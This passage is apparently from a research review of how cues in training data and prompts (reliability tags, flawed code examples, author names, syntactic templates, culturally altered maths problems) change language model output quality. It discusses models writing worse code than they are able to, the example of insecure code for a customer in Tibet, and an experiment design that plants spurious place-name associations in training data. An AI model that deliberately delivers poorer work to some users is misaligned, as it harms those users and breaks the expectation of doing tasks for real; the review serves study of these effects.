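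Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, but they also consider that it may only organise the text better, without learning anything about the quality of each group. They didn't report results with topic labels placed before test questions. That would have been a more direct test, because they could have compared topics with mostly good pages to topics with mostly bad ones. They also didn't study how post-training affects a model's response to labels.

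### Tags that mark reliable and unreliable statements

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used labels that indicated whether a statement was true, whereas the marker in the biography experiment indicated which facts would recur. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases such as "xyz" and used facts about them to further train Pythia, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

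1. The model read definitions stating that an alias stood for a certain person, along with separate questions and answers about the alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. About 1,000 people had definitions of each kind.
2. The model read definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag, but no questions or answers about them.

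The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more accurately about those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings, and described the differences as "small but significant".

In the second stage, the text of the definitions was equally easy to predict with either tag, so the model must have treated the tags differently because of something it learned in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as learning how to learn, since the tag affected how much the model absorbed from a document as well as how it continued one.

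The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When the tag was right only half the time, it had no effect on the model, but the model relied on it more as it became more reliable. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true definitions with the bad one, even though questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. A label that is usually right can therefore override the evidence in a particular case, as a spurious association does.

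The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages into one. The better performance with the new tag may mean that the tags' effect came mostly from the unreliable one, which made the model learn less from definitions than it otherwise would.

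The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. The researchers also found it in Meta's Llama 2 and, weakly, in a much smaller model that they trained from scratch on lists of numbers. So the effect does not depend on one model or on what a model already knows. They caution that all their data was artificial and that they cannot fully explain the effect.

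In a further test, the researchers placed each definition in the prompt, directly before the question. The model used definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable one, even for aliases it had never seen. This setup is more like a system prompt, because the tag was present when the model answered. However, the tag changed only whether the model relied on the definition beside it, and did not make its work careless in general.

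The two-stage result suggests another way that a topic could lead to poor work. Careful documents about a topic can weaken its association with poor work, but if the topic's name acts like an unreliable tag, a model might learn less from them than from equally good documents about something else. An early association with poor work would then be harder to correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test this with real topics, and they found only small differences even with nearly perfect tags, which suggests that a place name would have a slight effect.

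### Flawed code as a cue

In OpenAI's 2021 experiment, described at the start, Codex made more errors after subtly wrong examples than after correct ones, especially in larger models. The examples solved different problems from the one Codex was given, so it could not copy a wrong answer directly, but it could still have copied a type of mistake, such as counting one step too far. Using different problems makes the experiment better evidence that a model responds to code quality in general than one in which the flawed code does nearly the same job as the code the model has to write.

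*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also includes a condition with no examples. Codex did worse there than after correct examples, so part of the gap between the good-example and bad-example conditions may come from good examples helping rather than bad ones hurting. Codex also did not do its best work from a bare prompt. Chen and colleagues expected this, because a model that imitates public code will introduce flaws at some rate even when the prompt is fairly good.

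Chen and colleagues used the results to distinguish inability from what they call misalignment. They define a model as misaligned if it gives a worse answer than the user wants, even though it can give the better one and can tell which of the two the user wants. Codex's performance with correct examples showed that it could write better code. They did not directly demonstrate that Codex could tell which code the user wanted, but assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

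The distinction between having an ability and using it also matters for topic words. If a model writes a secure login page for a customer in Portugal and an insecure one for a customer in Tibet, it evidently can write the secure version, so the topic must have affected whether it used that ability.

Chen and colleagues predicted that the problem would persist, and probably get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training. *Inverse Scaling* later listed the result as a case of "unwanted imitation", in which better prediction of the training text makes a model less useful. The problem had persisted five years later, when coding agents in the 2026 study described earlier still imitated the insecure code around them. We can't tell from these studies whether the effect has grown since Codex, because their tasks and measures differ.

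The trend with size also depends on what researchers measure. Chen and colleagues asked Codex models of different sizes to set up encryption, using prompts that contained no deliberately flawed code. The models often chose clearly insecure settings, with no clear trend across a tenfold range of sizes, even though the larger models were better at solving programming problems. One would expect this if insecure settings are common in public code and the models reproduce them about as often as they occur there.

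Chen and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, labeling training code by quality and then asking for the "high quality" label when using the model. Gao and colleagues do something similar for web pages, with web addresses as the labels. Both methods rely on the assumption that a model can keep good and bad work apart if something marks the difference. The uneven-data hypothesis rests on the same assumption, except that the label is accidental.

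### What Codex learned about groups

The Codex paper also reports how models write about different religions. OpenAI made Codex by taking a GPT model trained on general text and training it further on code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues asked Codex and the general model GPT-3 to write about different religions, with Codex writing in program comments. Both models used words such as "terrorist" and "violent" more often about Islam than about other religions.

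The researchers then checked the comments in Codex's GitHub training data and found that negative words were not especially common near words for race, gender or religion. The association therefore probably came from the general text, and training on a large amount of code that lacked this association did not remove it.

This supports one part of the hypothesis, which is that a model can learn a hostile association from ordinary prose and keep it after being trained to write programs. This matters most for topics that few programs mention, such as Falun Gong.

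But the prompts asked the model to describe the groups, so religion was the subject of the task. Chen and colleagues did not test whether Codex wrote worse programs for a mosque than for a church. They also expected less of this bias in normal use, because programmers tend to give more precise and neutral prompts. Counting the words near a group's name is also a crude measure, since accusations and denials can contain the same words.

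### An author's name in the file

In the Copilot experiment described at the start, one change to the prompt was an author line naming the well-known developer Andrey Petrov, lead author of Python's most popular outside library at the time. The researchers reasoned that someone had probably checked Petrov's code for security flaws because so many people use it, so his name might steer Copilot towards good practice.

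Copilot's programs were flawed 16% of the time when the prompt included Petrov's name and 46% when it included the name of the study's lead author. If this were the only comparison, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But neither rate differs significantly from the 24% with no name, and the researchers tried 17 versions of the prompt, which makes 136 possible pairs to compare.

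The other results in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* show more clearly how much Copilot's output varied. Several changes to the prompt had no obvious connection with quality, or should have made the code better.

| Change to the prompt | Flawed programs |
|---|---|
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| "Delete" in place of "remove" in a comment | 9 of 25 |
| A note reading "fixed" | 9 of 25 |
| The words "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
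| The explanatory comment left out | 13 of 25 |
| The comment moved inside the function | 6 of 25 |
| Database login details kept out of the code | 8 of 25 |
| A different database library (PostgreSQL) | 6 of 24 |
| A different database library (SQLite) | 9 of 25 |

Copilot wrote more flawed programs when asked for secure code than when given no such request. Of the 14 prompt changes that did not add a neighbouring database function, 12 had higher flaw rates than the unchanged prompt. Either almost any edit made Copilot's code worse, or the unchanged prompt happened to produce unusually few flaws.

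The second explanation can account for the numbers. Without the two prompts that had a neighbouring database function, 135 of the 371 programs Copilot wrote (36%) were flawed. If the true rate were 36% for all 15 remaining prompts, there would be nearly a one in five chance of seeing at least as much variation as the researchers did. This calculation is rough because the programs for each prompt were a list of distinct suggestions, not independent attempts. But it means the experiment can't show that an author's name matters.

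It can't rule out an effect either. If Petrov's name really lowered the rate from 24% to 16%, an experiment would need nearly 400 programs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An author's name should also be a stronger cue than a customer's location, because it identifies who wrote the file, whereas "for a company based in Tibet" gives no information about who the programmer is or how good they are.

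### Faults that models inherit from training data

In the experiments with flawed prompts, models respond to code they can see, but a model may also reproduce a mistake that appeared only in its training data. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for this in seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and StarCoder2, in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They took 546 bugs that programmers had found and fixed in open-source Java projects. For each bug, they gave the model all the code before the faulty line, had it write the next line, and compared that line with the original mistake and the fix.

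On average, a model produced 151 lines that matched the repair and 149 that matched the bug, counting close matches as well as exact ones. The remaining lines resembled neither. GPT-4 correctly completed 12.3% of the lines that had historically contained bugs, compared with 29.9% of lines in normal code. About 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%.

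In one case, the program had to read the outlines of two shapes, and the programmer had used the first shape twice. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have seen the faulty version in training, since old versions of a file remain online after someone fixes it. But the mistake is easy to make when writing two nearly identical lines, so GPT-3.5 could have made it without seeing the original. An exact copy of a long or unusual mistake would be better evidence that the model had memorized it.

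The lower accuracy on these lines is also hard to interpret because programmers had already got every one wrong, so the lines were probably more difficult than average. Guo and colleagues did not vary the quality of the surrounding code, and the models they tested are now old. Their study suggests that errors in training data can reappear in a model's output, but not that the model was responding to signs of poor work in the context.

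A model that has memorised a faulty line will tend to repeat it whoever the customer is. A topic word would change the result only if the model linked that fault, or faults in general, to the topic. The old versions of files that Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack v2 could explain why StarCoder2 makes mistakes, but not why it would make more of them for one place than for another.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. They identified 12 recurring relationships between faults in training data and faults in generated code. To illustrate, they describe a program in the training data that fetches the weather with a library that current versions of Python no longer include, and a generated program that uses the same library to fetch a share price.

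He et al. cite some experiments in which researchers changed the quality of a model's code, in particular settings, by filtering or rewriting its training data or changing the mixture. Much of their other evidence comes from audits of datasets and comparisons between models. They found that few studies isolate one property of the data while keeping the model and the way people use it the same. They also note that developers often don't disclose their training data, which makes it impossible to trace a particular flaw to its source.

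The review therefore supports the general claim that flawed training code contributes to flawed output, but it gives much less support to claims about narrow properties, such as the quality of programs that mention a certain region.

### How weak a cue is a topic word?

The labels and examples in these experiments were much better guides to quality than a topic word is likely to be, since careful and careless people both write about topics such as Tibet. In the biography experiment, the marker appeared on every useful document and on no junk. In the first version of the tag experiment, the tag was always right. Three buggy solutions in a row are strong evidence that the next one will have a bug.

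The tag experiment offers a way to compare the strength of different cues. With equal numbers of true and false definitions, a tag that is right with probability α is more common on false definitions than on true ones by a factor of

r = α / (1 − α)

A tag that is right 95% of the time has an r of 19. The topic word in the opening example was five times as common in careless documents as in careful ones, which is equivalent to a tag that is right 83% of the time. A word that is twice as common is equivalent to a tag that is right 67% of the time, and one that is 1.2 times as common to a tag that is right 55% of the time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no effect at 50% and a growing effect above it. Without measurements of real text, nobody knows the equivalent percentages for the names of places and groups, but many are probably close to 50%.

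A weak cue such as a topic word matters most when a model has little other evidence. This is often the case in a system prompt, which comes before everything else. When the model reads "for a company based in Tibet", it may have only one general sentence to go on. In the middle of a long document, a model can already infer most of what it can learn about the author from the writing style, so the topic adds little. Similarly, once the model has written 50 lines of tidy code, its own work may have become a stronger cue than the topic. If so, the topic should do most of its harm in the early decisions, such as whether to check who is logged in.

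The training experiments also leave out post-training, which could weaken or strengthen a cue's effect. Gao and colleagues tested models without post-training, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave Pythia extra training on artificial facts but did not turn it into an assistant.

An experiment could fill this gap by planting a weak association in realistic training data. Researchers would invent several place names, so that the model had no earlier associations with them, and put them in comments at the top of real programs. Some names would appear equally often above secure and insecure programs. Others would be twice, five times or 20 times as common above insecure ones. After training the model on this data, the researchers would ask it to write the same programs for customers in each place, then repeat the requests after post-training.

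If the planted associations caused worse code, the vulnerability rate should rise with the strength of the association. The names with no association would show whether an unfamiliar name alone makes the code worse. With the invented flaw rates from the worked example, about 240 programs for each version of the prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a name that was five times as common above insecure code as above secure code. Testing several names at each strength would make the results less sensitive to any one name that resembled a real place.

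The insecure training programs should also contain different flaws from those in the test. For example, the researchers could put the names above programs that store passwords badly, then test whether the names also make the model write code vulnerable to SQL injection. The model would have learned to associate the places with one particular mistake if only its password storage got worse, but to expect careless work in general if its database queries did too. The uneven-data hypothesis can explain poor results across many kinds of task only if models learn this general expectation.

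## Sentence patterns that models tie to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a spurious association in several models and measured how much it lowered their accuracy. The association linked a sentence's grammar to a kind of fact.

A syntactic template describes a sentence's grammar as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "When was Mozart born?" share the template adverb, verb, proper noun, participle. If this template appeared mostly in questions about places in a model's training text, the model might answer the second question with a country instead of a date.

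Models repeat such sequences from their training text. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) examined film-review summaries written by OLMo, a model with public training data. It found 35 recurring sequences of five to eight parts of speech, 33 of which also occurred in the pretraining text. Sequences that short are common in English, so the overlap is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model links these sequences to films.

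### Answering from the pattern

In the best-known example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning. The template may have prompted the answer, or the model may connect Paris with France regardless of the question.

Another example is harder to explain by memorization. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a tweet about watching the film *Serendipity* and asked how its attitude would not be labelled, with positive, negative and neutral as the options. The model's output said the label would be positive, which answers the same question without the "not". It may have responded to the familiar form of the question and missed the "not", or it may have treated the odd wording as a mistake.

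### How the researchers planted the association

Shaib and colleagues took 17 kinds of fact from a dataset based on Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a creative work. They gave each kind its own template and wrote 21,606 training examples. By their definition, a template *t* is spuriously predictive of a subject *d* when

P(t | d) is much larger than P(t)

Every fact of one kind in this dataset uses the same template, so P(t | d) is 1. If the 17 kinds were equally common, P(t) would be about 6%.

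They then trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, using both base and post-trained versions. To test them, they wrote five variants of each sentence, which the model had to complete. For a place and its country, the variants look like this:

| Variant | Example, where the expected answer is "Spain" |
|---|---|
| Exact | Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
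| Synonym | Catalonia is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Catalonia is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Disfluent | Catalonia operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Catalonia and … |

The first four change words within the template, while the paraphrase expresses the same meaning in a different sentence pattern. The researchers also ran a crossed test, asking for one kind of fact with a sentence written for another. For instance, they put a place into the sentence for genres and still expected the country as the answer.

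### What happened when pattern and subject no longer matched

| Model | Exact, matched | Exact, crossed | Paraphrase, matched | Paraphrase, crossed | Disfluent, matched | Disfluent, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1B | 91% | 35% | 47% | 42% | 14% | 18% |
| Base, 7B | 92% | 47% | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Base, 13B | 94% | 37% | 81% | 55% | 7% | 9% |
| Post-trained, 1B | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% | 24% | 25% |
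| Post-trained, 7B | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% | 22% | 27% |
| Post-trained, 13B | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% | 13% | 24% |

Synonyms and antonyms gave results close to those for the exact wording, with 90% to 93% correct when matched and 35% to 56% when crossed. With the disfluent sentences excluded, crossing lowered the base models' accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 51 points matches the average drop across all six models for the exact wording alone.

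The post-trained models lost about as much as the base models. But the researchers planted the association after post-training, so the result doesn't show whether post-training would weaken an association learned in pretraining.

The paraphrases help separate two causes of the drop. A crossed sentence removes the familiar pattern and adds a misleading one, whereas a matched paraphrase only removes the familiar pattern. The paraphrase accounts for 44 of the 56 points lost by the 1B base model but only 13 of the 57 lost by the 13B base model, which suggests that the misleading pattern caused most of the larger model's drop.

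Crossing the paraphrases also lowered the scores of the two 13B models by 26 and 34 points, even though those sentences no longer followed the trained templates. The larger models had probably tied each kind of fact to something besides the sequence of parts of speech, such as particular words.

The disfluent sentences are the exception to the general pattern, with accuracy of at most 28% and no drop from crossing. These sentences keep the template exactly, so accuracy should have been near 90% if the template alone had triggered the answer. The models evidently needed plausible words as well. Zewe writes in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense, but in the planted experiment they did so at most 28% of the time.

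### Were the crossed answers really wrong?

The researchers kept every sentence neutral so that its words would not reveal the subject. "Catalonia has a fundamental association with" could therefore end with Spain, Barcelona or the Catalan language. In training, the template was the main clue to which fact the researchers wanted.

Some of the published errors fit this explanation. When a sentence about Catalonia used the wording that stood for "what type of thing is this?" in training, the post-trained 7B model answered "province" instead of "Spain". That is close to a correct answer to the training question. The model had clearly learned the association, but the errors are weaker evidence that it ignored meaning, because the sentences contained so little meaning.

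The antonyms have a similar problem, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be connected, so "Spain" is still a reasonable answer. Even a sentence that did reverse the meaning would have no single correct completion, since Catalonia is unconnected to many things.

### Separating memory from reliance on the pattern

A model that has memorised the association between Paris and France will answer correctly under any template. Shaib and colleagues compare results across variants of the prompt to distinguish such memorisation from reliance on the template.

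| What the model has learned | Matched sentences | Crossed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The task | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
| The pair of names | High on every variant | High on every variant |
| The exact prompt | High on the exact wording only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| A link between words and subject | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low on every variant |
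| A link between template and subject | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Much lower |

The large drop on crossed sentences shows that memorised pairs can't fully explain the OLMo-2 results, but it doesn't show what else the models learned. High scores on antonyms are consistent with a link between the subject and the template, while low scores on disfluent sentences are consistent with a link between the subject and the words. The models may have learned a mixture of the two.

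### The test on existing models

Researchers usually don't know which templates appeared with which subjects in an existing model's training data, so Shaib and colleagues used whether the model answered correctly as a proxy. They took tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training examples built from fixed templates, and tried each item with every template. They treated a combination of item and template as matched if the model answered correctly and as crossed if it didn't. They left out items that the model got right with every template.

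They then reworded the prompts and tested the two groups again. The table gives the results with synonyms for two tasks, judging a tweet's sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Tweets, matched | Tweets, crossed | Sentence pairs, matched | Sentence pairs, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
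| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

These gaps are poor evidence of a link between template and subject, because the way the researchers formed the groups would produce gaps even without one. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half of all combinations of item and template, and a 20% chance on the other half. Suppose also that rewording a prompt amounts to a second, independent attempt. The model would then get 68% of the combinations it first got right correct again, compared with 32% of those it first got wrong. That 36-point gap is about the size of OLMo-2's on tweets, and it comes entirely from some combinations being harder than others.

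The samples also appear to be very small. The study gives no item counts, but GPT-4o-mini's four scores on matched tweets all fit a sample of eight, and its four scores on crossed tweets all fit a sample of nine. Llama's scores fit samples of six and nine. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and the researchers call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

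They attribute Llama's steady scores on sentence pairs to memorisation. Llama may instead have worked out the task from the sentences and the list of possible answers, which would make the wording of the instruction matter less.

Scoring could also contribute to the gaps, because the researchers searched each response for the correct label, so a correct answer in other words would count as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that rigid scoring can greatly exaggerate the effect of wording. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points when answers were scored automatically from answer probabilities, but only 0.5 points when an LLM judge assessed the written answers. Even so, human annotators found that for 27% of questions, at least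 one template changed whether the answer was correct.

Shaib and colleagues also found that learned sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

A better crossed test would choose the matched and crossed templates from the training data before running the model. OLMo-2's data is public, so researchers could look for a template that is common with subject A and rare with subject B, and another with the opposite distribution. Writing a(A, B) for accuracy on subject A with subject B's template, the effect of the association is

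½ × [a(A, A) + a(B, B) − a(A, B) − a(B, A)]

If one template is harder to understand than the other, it lowers one matched score and one crossed score by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. The same happens if one subject is harder than the other. The remaining difference shows how much the mismatch itself lowers the scores.

### How much sentence form matters in ordinary use

Later work suggests that the planted association was much stronger than most natural ones. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of exam questions, for example from active to passive, without changing the words much. This lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points across 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 7.7 points, though some of that drop came from damage to the questions. For example, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's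 "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities", which is not the name of his theory.

Kostić and colleagues didn't give questions a structure associated with another subject, so their results don't contradict those for OLMo-2. They do suggest that an unfamiliar structure usually does little harm by itself. It may do more harm in mathematics. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that models often failed problems with unusual sentence structures, even when they could solve simpler or more standard versions. The paper attributes these failures to the structure prompting the wrong method, but convoluted sentences may also just be harder to follow.

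Developers can reduce such effects by varying the training prompts. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the accuracy of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models differed by as much as 15 points between phrasings of the same questions. The developers then trained on prompts of which 75% had varied instructions and 25% had standard ones, and the variation in accuracy roughly halved. For topic words, developers could similarly include careful work on many subjects and for many places, so that no name predicts poor quality.

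### From sentence patterns to topic words

The experiment with a planted pattern supports the second step of the uneven-data hypothesis, because the models learned that pattern from the data and it strongly affected their answers. But like the labels in the earlier training experiments, the template was a far more reliable cue than a place name is. The harm was also different, because answering "province" is a failure to retrieve the right fact, not careless work.

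Sentence form may also be easier for a model to use than a noun. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), models learned an artificial set of nouns, some tied to an object's shape and others to its texture. For the texture nouns, they chose the correct feature 98% to 100% of the time when the sentence frame indicated it, but only 14% to 24% of the time from the noun alone. The low scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer with shapes, which dominated the training text.

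When two cues always occur together in training, testing a model on examples that contain only one of them can show which it learned. Researchers using tools from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for 37 features of text in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*. In one case, they trained a small Qwen model to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose. When they gave it English passages containing code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language. Models tended to rely on features that ran through a whole passage, such as its language. Lying and harmful advice were among the features they relied on least.

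Insecure code may be similarly hard for a model to notice, so if a place name often appeared alongside it, the model might rely on the name instead. In the same experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. A widely discussed place could therefore have enough careful documents to break a bad association even if most text about it was poor, while a rarely mentioned place might not. However, these results come from classification, and the write-up gives its overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

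An irrelevant phrase can also change a model's accuracy even when the phrase has no obvious association with quality. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that never mentioned the task but improved the results. With the best ones, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 73% over seven tests, compared with 60% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. The prompts' effect depended heavily on the model and test. The researchers selected these prompts from many candidates, so the results show how much an unusual phrase can change accuracy but don't measure the effect of a typical place name.

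A crossed test could help separate the effects of uneven training data from these other effects. In the experiment with invented place names suggested earlier, the training text could pair one name with secure database code and insecure login pages, and another name with insecure database code and secure login pages. If the model learned those associations, each name should make its code worse for one kind of program and better for the other. Distraction or a general aversion to one of the names should not produce that reversal.

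## Accuracy when names, places or the user's background change

If topic words lower the quality of a model's work, as the third step of the uneven-data hypothesis requires, the effect should also appear outside code. School maths is convenient for testing this because a word problem has one correct answer, so researchers can score it without a scanner or an LLM judge. They can also move the story to another country without changing the arithmetic.

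### Maths problems set in other countries

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, changed the cultural details in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Of its 1,319 test questions, 1,198 contained such details. GPT-4o marked them, the researchers corrected its work, and a script replaced the names, foods, currencies and family terms with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname. The numbers stayed the same. For example, a question about Lisa and Peter selling chocolate bars became, in the Pakistani version, a question about Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah selling sai bhaji, a spinach dish.

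The researchers asked each of 14 models every question three times and counted a model as correct on a question only if all three answers were right. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on the originals | Smallest drop (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 0.3 (Haiti) | 1.1 (Pakistan) |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0.7 (Haiti) | 2.0 (Pakistan) |
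| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 1.8 (Haiti) | 2.9 (Pakistan) |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 1.7 (Moldova) | 4.6 (Somalia) |
| Mistral Saba | 87% | 0.3 (Pakistan) | 1.3 (Moldova) |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77% | 1.7 (Pakistan) | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 3.5 (Solomon Islands) | 5.9 (Somalia) |

Every model did worse on every country's version, and 51 of the 84 drops were significant at the 5% level. The average drop ranged from 1.8 points for Haiti to 2.5 for Somalia.

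Because each adapted question has an original, the researchers could use a test that looks only at the questions whose result changed. If a model got *b* questions right only in the original version and *c* right only in the adapted version, then approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For Llama 3.1 8B and Somalia, b was 185 and c was 114, so z is 4.1. For GPT-4o and Pakistan, b was 45 and c was 21, so z is 3.0. Chance alone would rarely produce drops this large. The small model was also erratic, gaining 114 questions while losing 185.

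### What kind of mistakes the models added

A language model sorted 18,887 wrong answers by type. Reasoning errors made up 54.7% and calculation errors 34.5%, while misunderstandings of family relationships or currencies made up only 8.5%. But these totals include errors on the original questions and errors on the adapted ones that the models would have made anyway. Subtracting the errors on the originals gives a better estimate of the adaptation's effect.

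| Type of error | Original questions | Average adapted version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,362 | 1,495 | +133 |
| Calculation | 890 | 938 | +48 |
| Unit or currency | 0 | 124 | +124 |
| Family relationship | 65 | 131 | +66 |
| Misread problem | 0 | 49 | +49 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 24 | +24 |

Currencies and family relationships account for 43% of the additional errors. If quality matching led models to produce careless work, they should make more arithmetic errors, but the 48 extra calculation errors amount to only three or four questions per model, out of 1,198. Even if carelessness also caused every extra reasoning error, the two types together would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point.

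These counts are rough. They show no currency errors on the originals, which is odd. The labelling model may have used that category only when the currency was foreign. The breakdown also lists 3,276 errors for Llama 3.1 70B, although its accuracy implies about 1,000.

Some of the replacements changed what the question meant. In one original question, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip, and the solver must infer that they need two plane tickets. In the Solomon Islands version, Mary gives the trip to her "tambu man", or father-in-law. GPT-4o counted only one ticket, which is a sensible reading of a present for a father-in-law.

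Another question asks how many legs the dogs, cats and birds in a pet shop have. The Somali version replaces these animals with "maroodi", "shabeel" and "gorgor". Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook the gorgor, which replaced the birds, for giraffes and gave them four legs each. The Somali version therefore tests vocabulary rather than arithmetic.

The script may also have damaged the formatting. In the published examples, ".75 gift bags" became ". 75 gift bags", and "$.1" became "HTG .1", which GPT-4o read as one Haitian gourde instead of a tenth of one. Karim and colleagues suggest that the model was unfamiliar with fractional amounts of gourdes. The unusual spacing is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve Haiti.

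They also argue that familiarity can help, because Mistral Saba, which Mistral trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia, lost almost no accuracy on the Pakistani questions. However, it lost almost none on the Haitian questions either, so it may just be less sensitive to such changes in general.

### Memory of the original questions

GSM8K is public, so the models may have seen its questions in training. If so, any rewriting would take away the advantage of having seen them, even if the new names were also American. Karim and colleagues mention this risk but did not include a version with different American names and foods, which would have measured it.

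Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In some sets they changed only names, including those of people, places, foods and currencies. In others they changed only the numbers, or both. When only the names changed, the models' accuracy on the original questions was close to the middle of their scores on the new sets. Accuracy fell more when the numbers changed.

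This suggests that an unfamiliar name does little damage by itself. The error counts in *Lost in Cultural Translation* support this, since questions involving people were slightly under-represented among the errors and those involving money or food were over-represented. But the control is too coarse to be conclusive, because the typical drop in the cultural study is only about two points, or two questions out of 100.

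It is also unclear whether altered questions are harder at all. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models on the version of GSM-Symbolic with both new names and new numbers. After allowing for differences in difficulty between templates, they found a significant change in accuracy for only eight models. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the significant effect in half of those cases. For five of the eight, the drop was no longer significant with any of four differently worded prompts.

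Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results would not be statistically significant under the assumptions in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique of their statistics. Altering a question could still have a small effect that 100 original questions are too few to reveal.

*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) found larger drops in one model and none in another. The researchers adapted all 1,319 test questions for India, China, Japan, Korea and a group of African countries, then tested six open-weight models with five styles of prompt. Averaged over the prompts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13 points lower on the African version than on the original questions, and 8.7 points lower on the Japanese one. Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than on the originals.

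All six models saw the same questions, so Gemma's results are evidence that most of the adapted questions remained solvable. Llama's losses are probably due more to Llama than to faulty rewriting. We can't tell from them whether Llama had memorised the originals, struggled with unfamiliar words or associated Africa with poor work. In an example from Mixtral, another of the models, only the name changed, from Jim to Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken. Mixtral solved the problem for Jim but failed it for the other five, each time leaving out that the activity happened three times a week. Tomar and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the drop, so it can't show how often a name alone has that effect.

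Newer models seem to cope well with changed names. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on altered maths problems in several languages. It found that performance is "less sensitive to name variation". The models in the two cultural studies are older, dating from early 2025 or before.

### Distraction by an irrelevant sentence

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether models make mistakes when a problem includes a sentence or clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

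With the extra clause, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, the strongest model in the test, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini's accuracy was more than 65 percentage points lower than on the original GSM8K questions. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not generally restore their accuracy.

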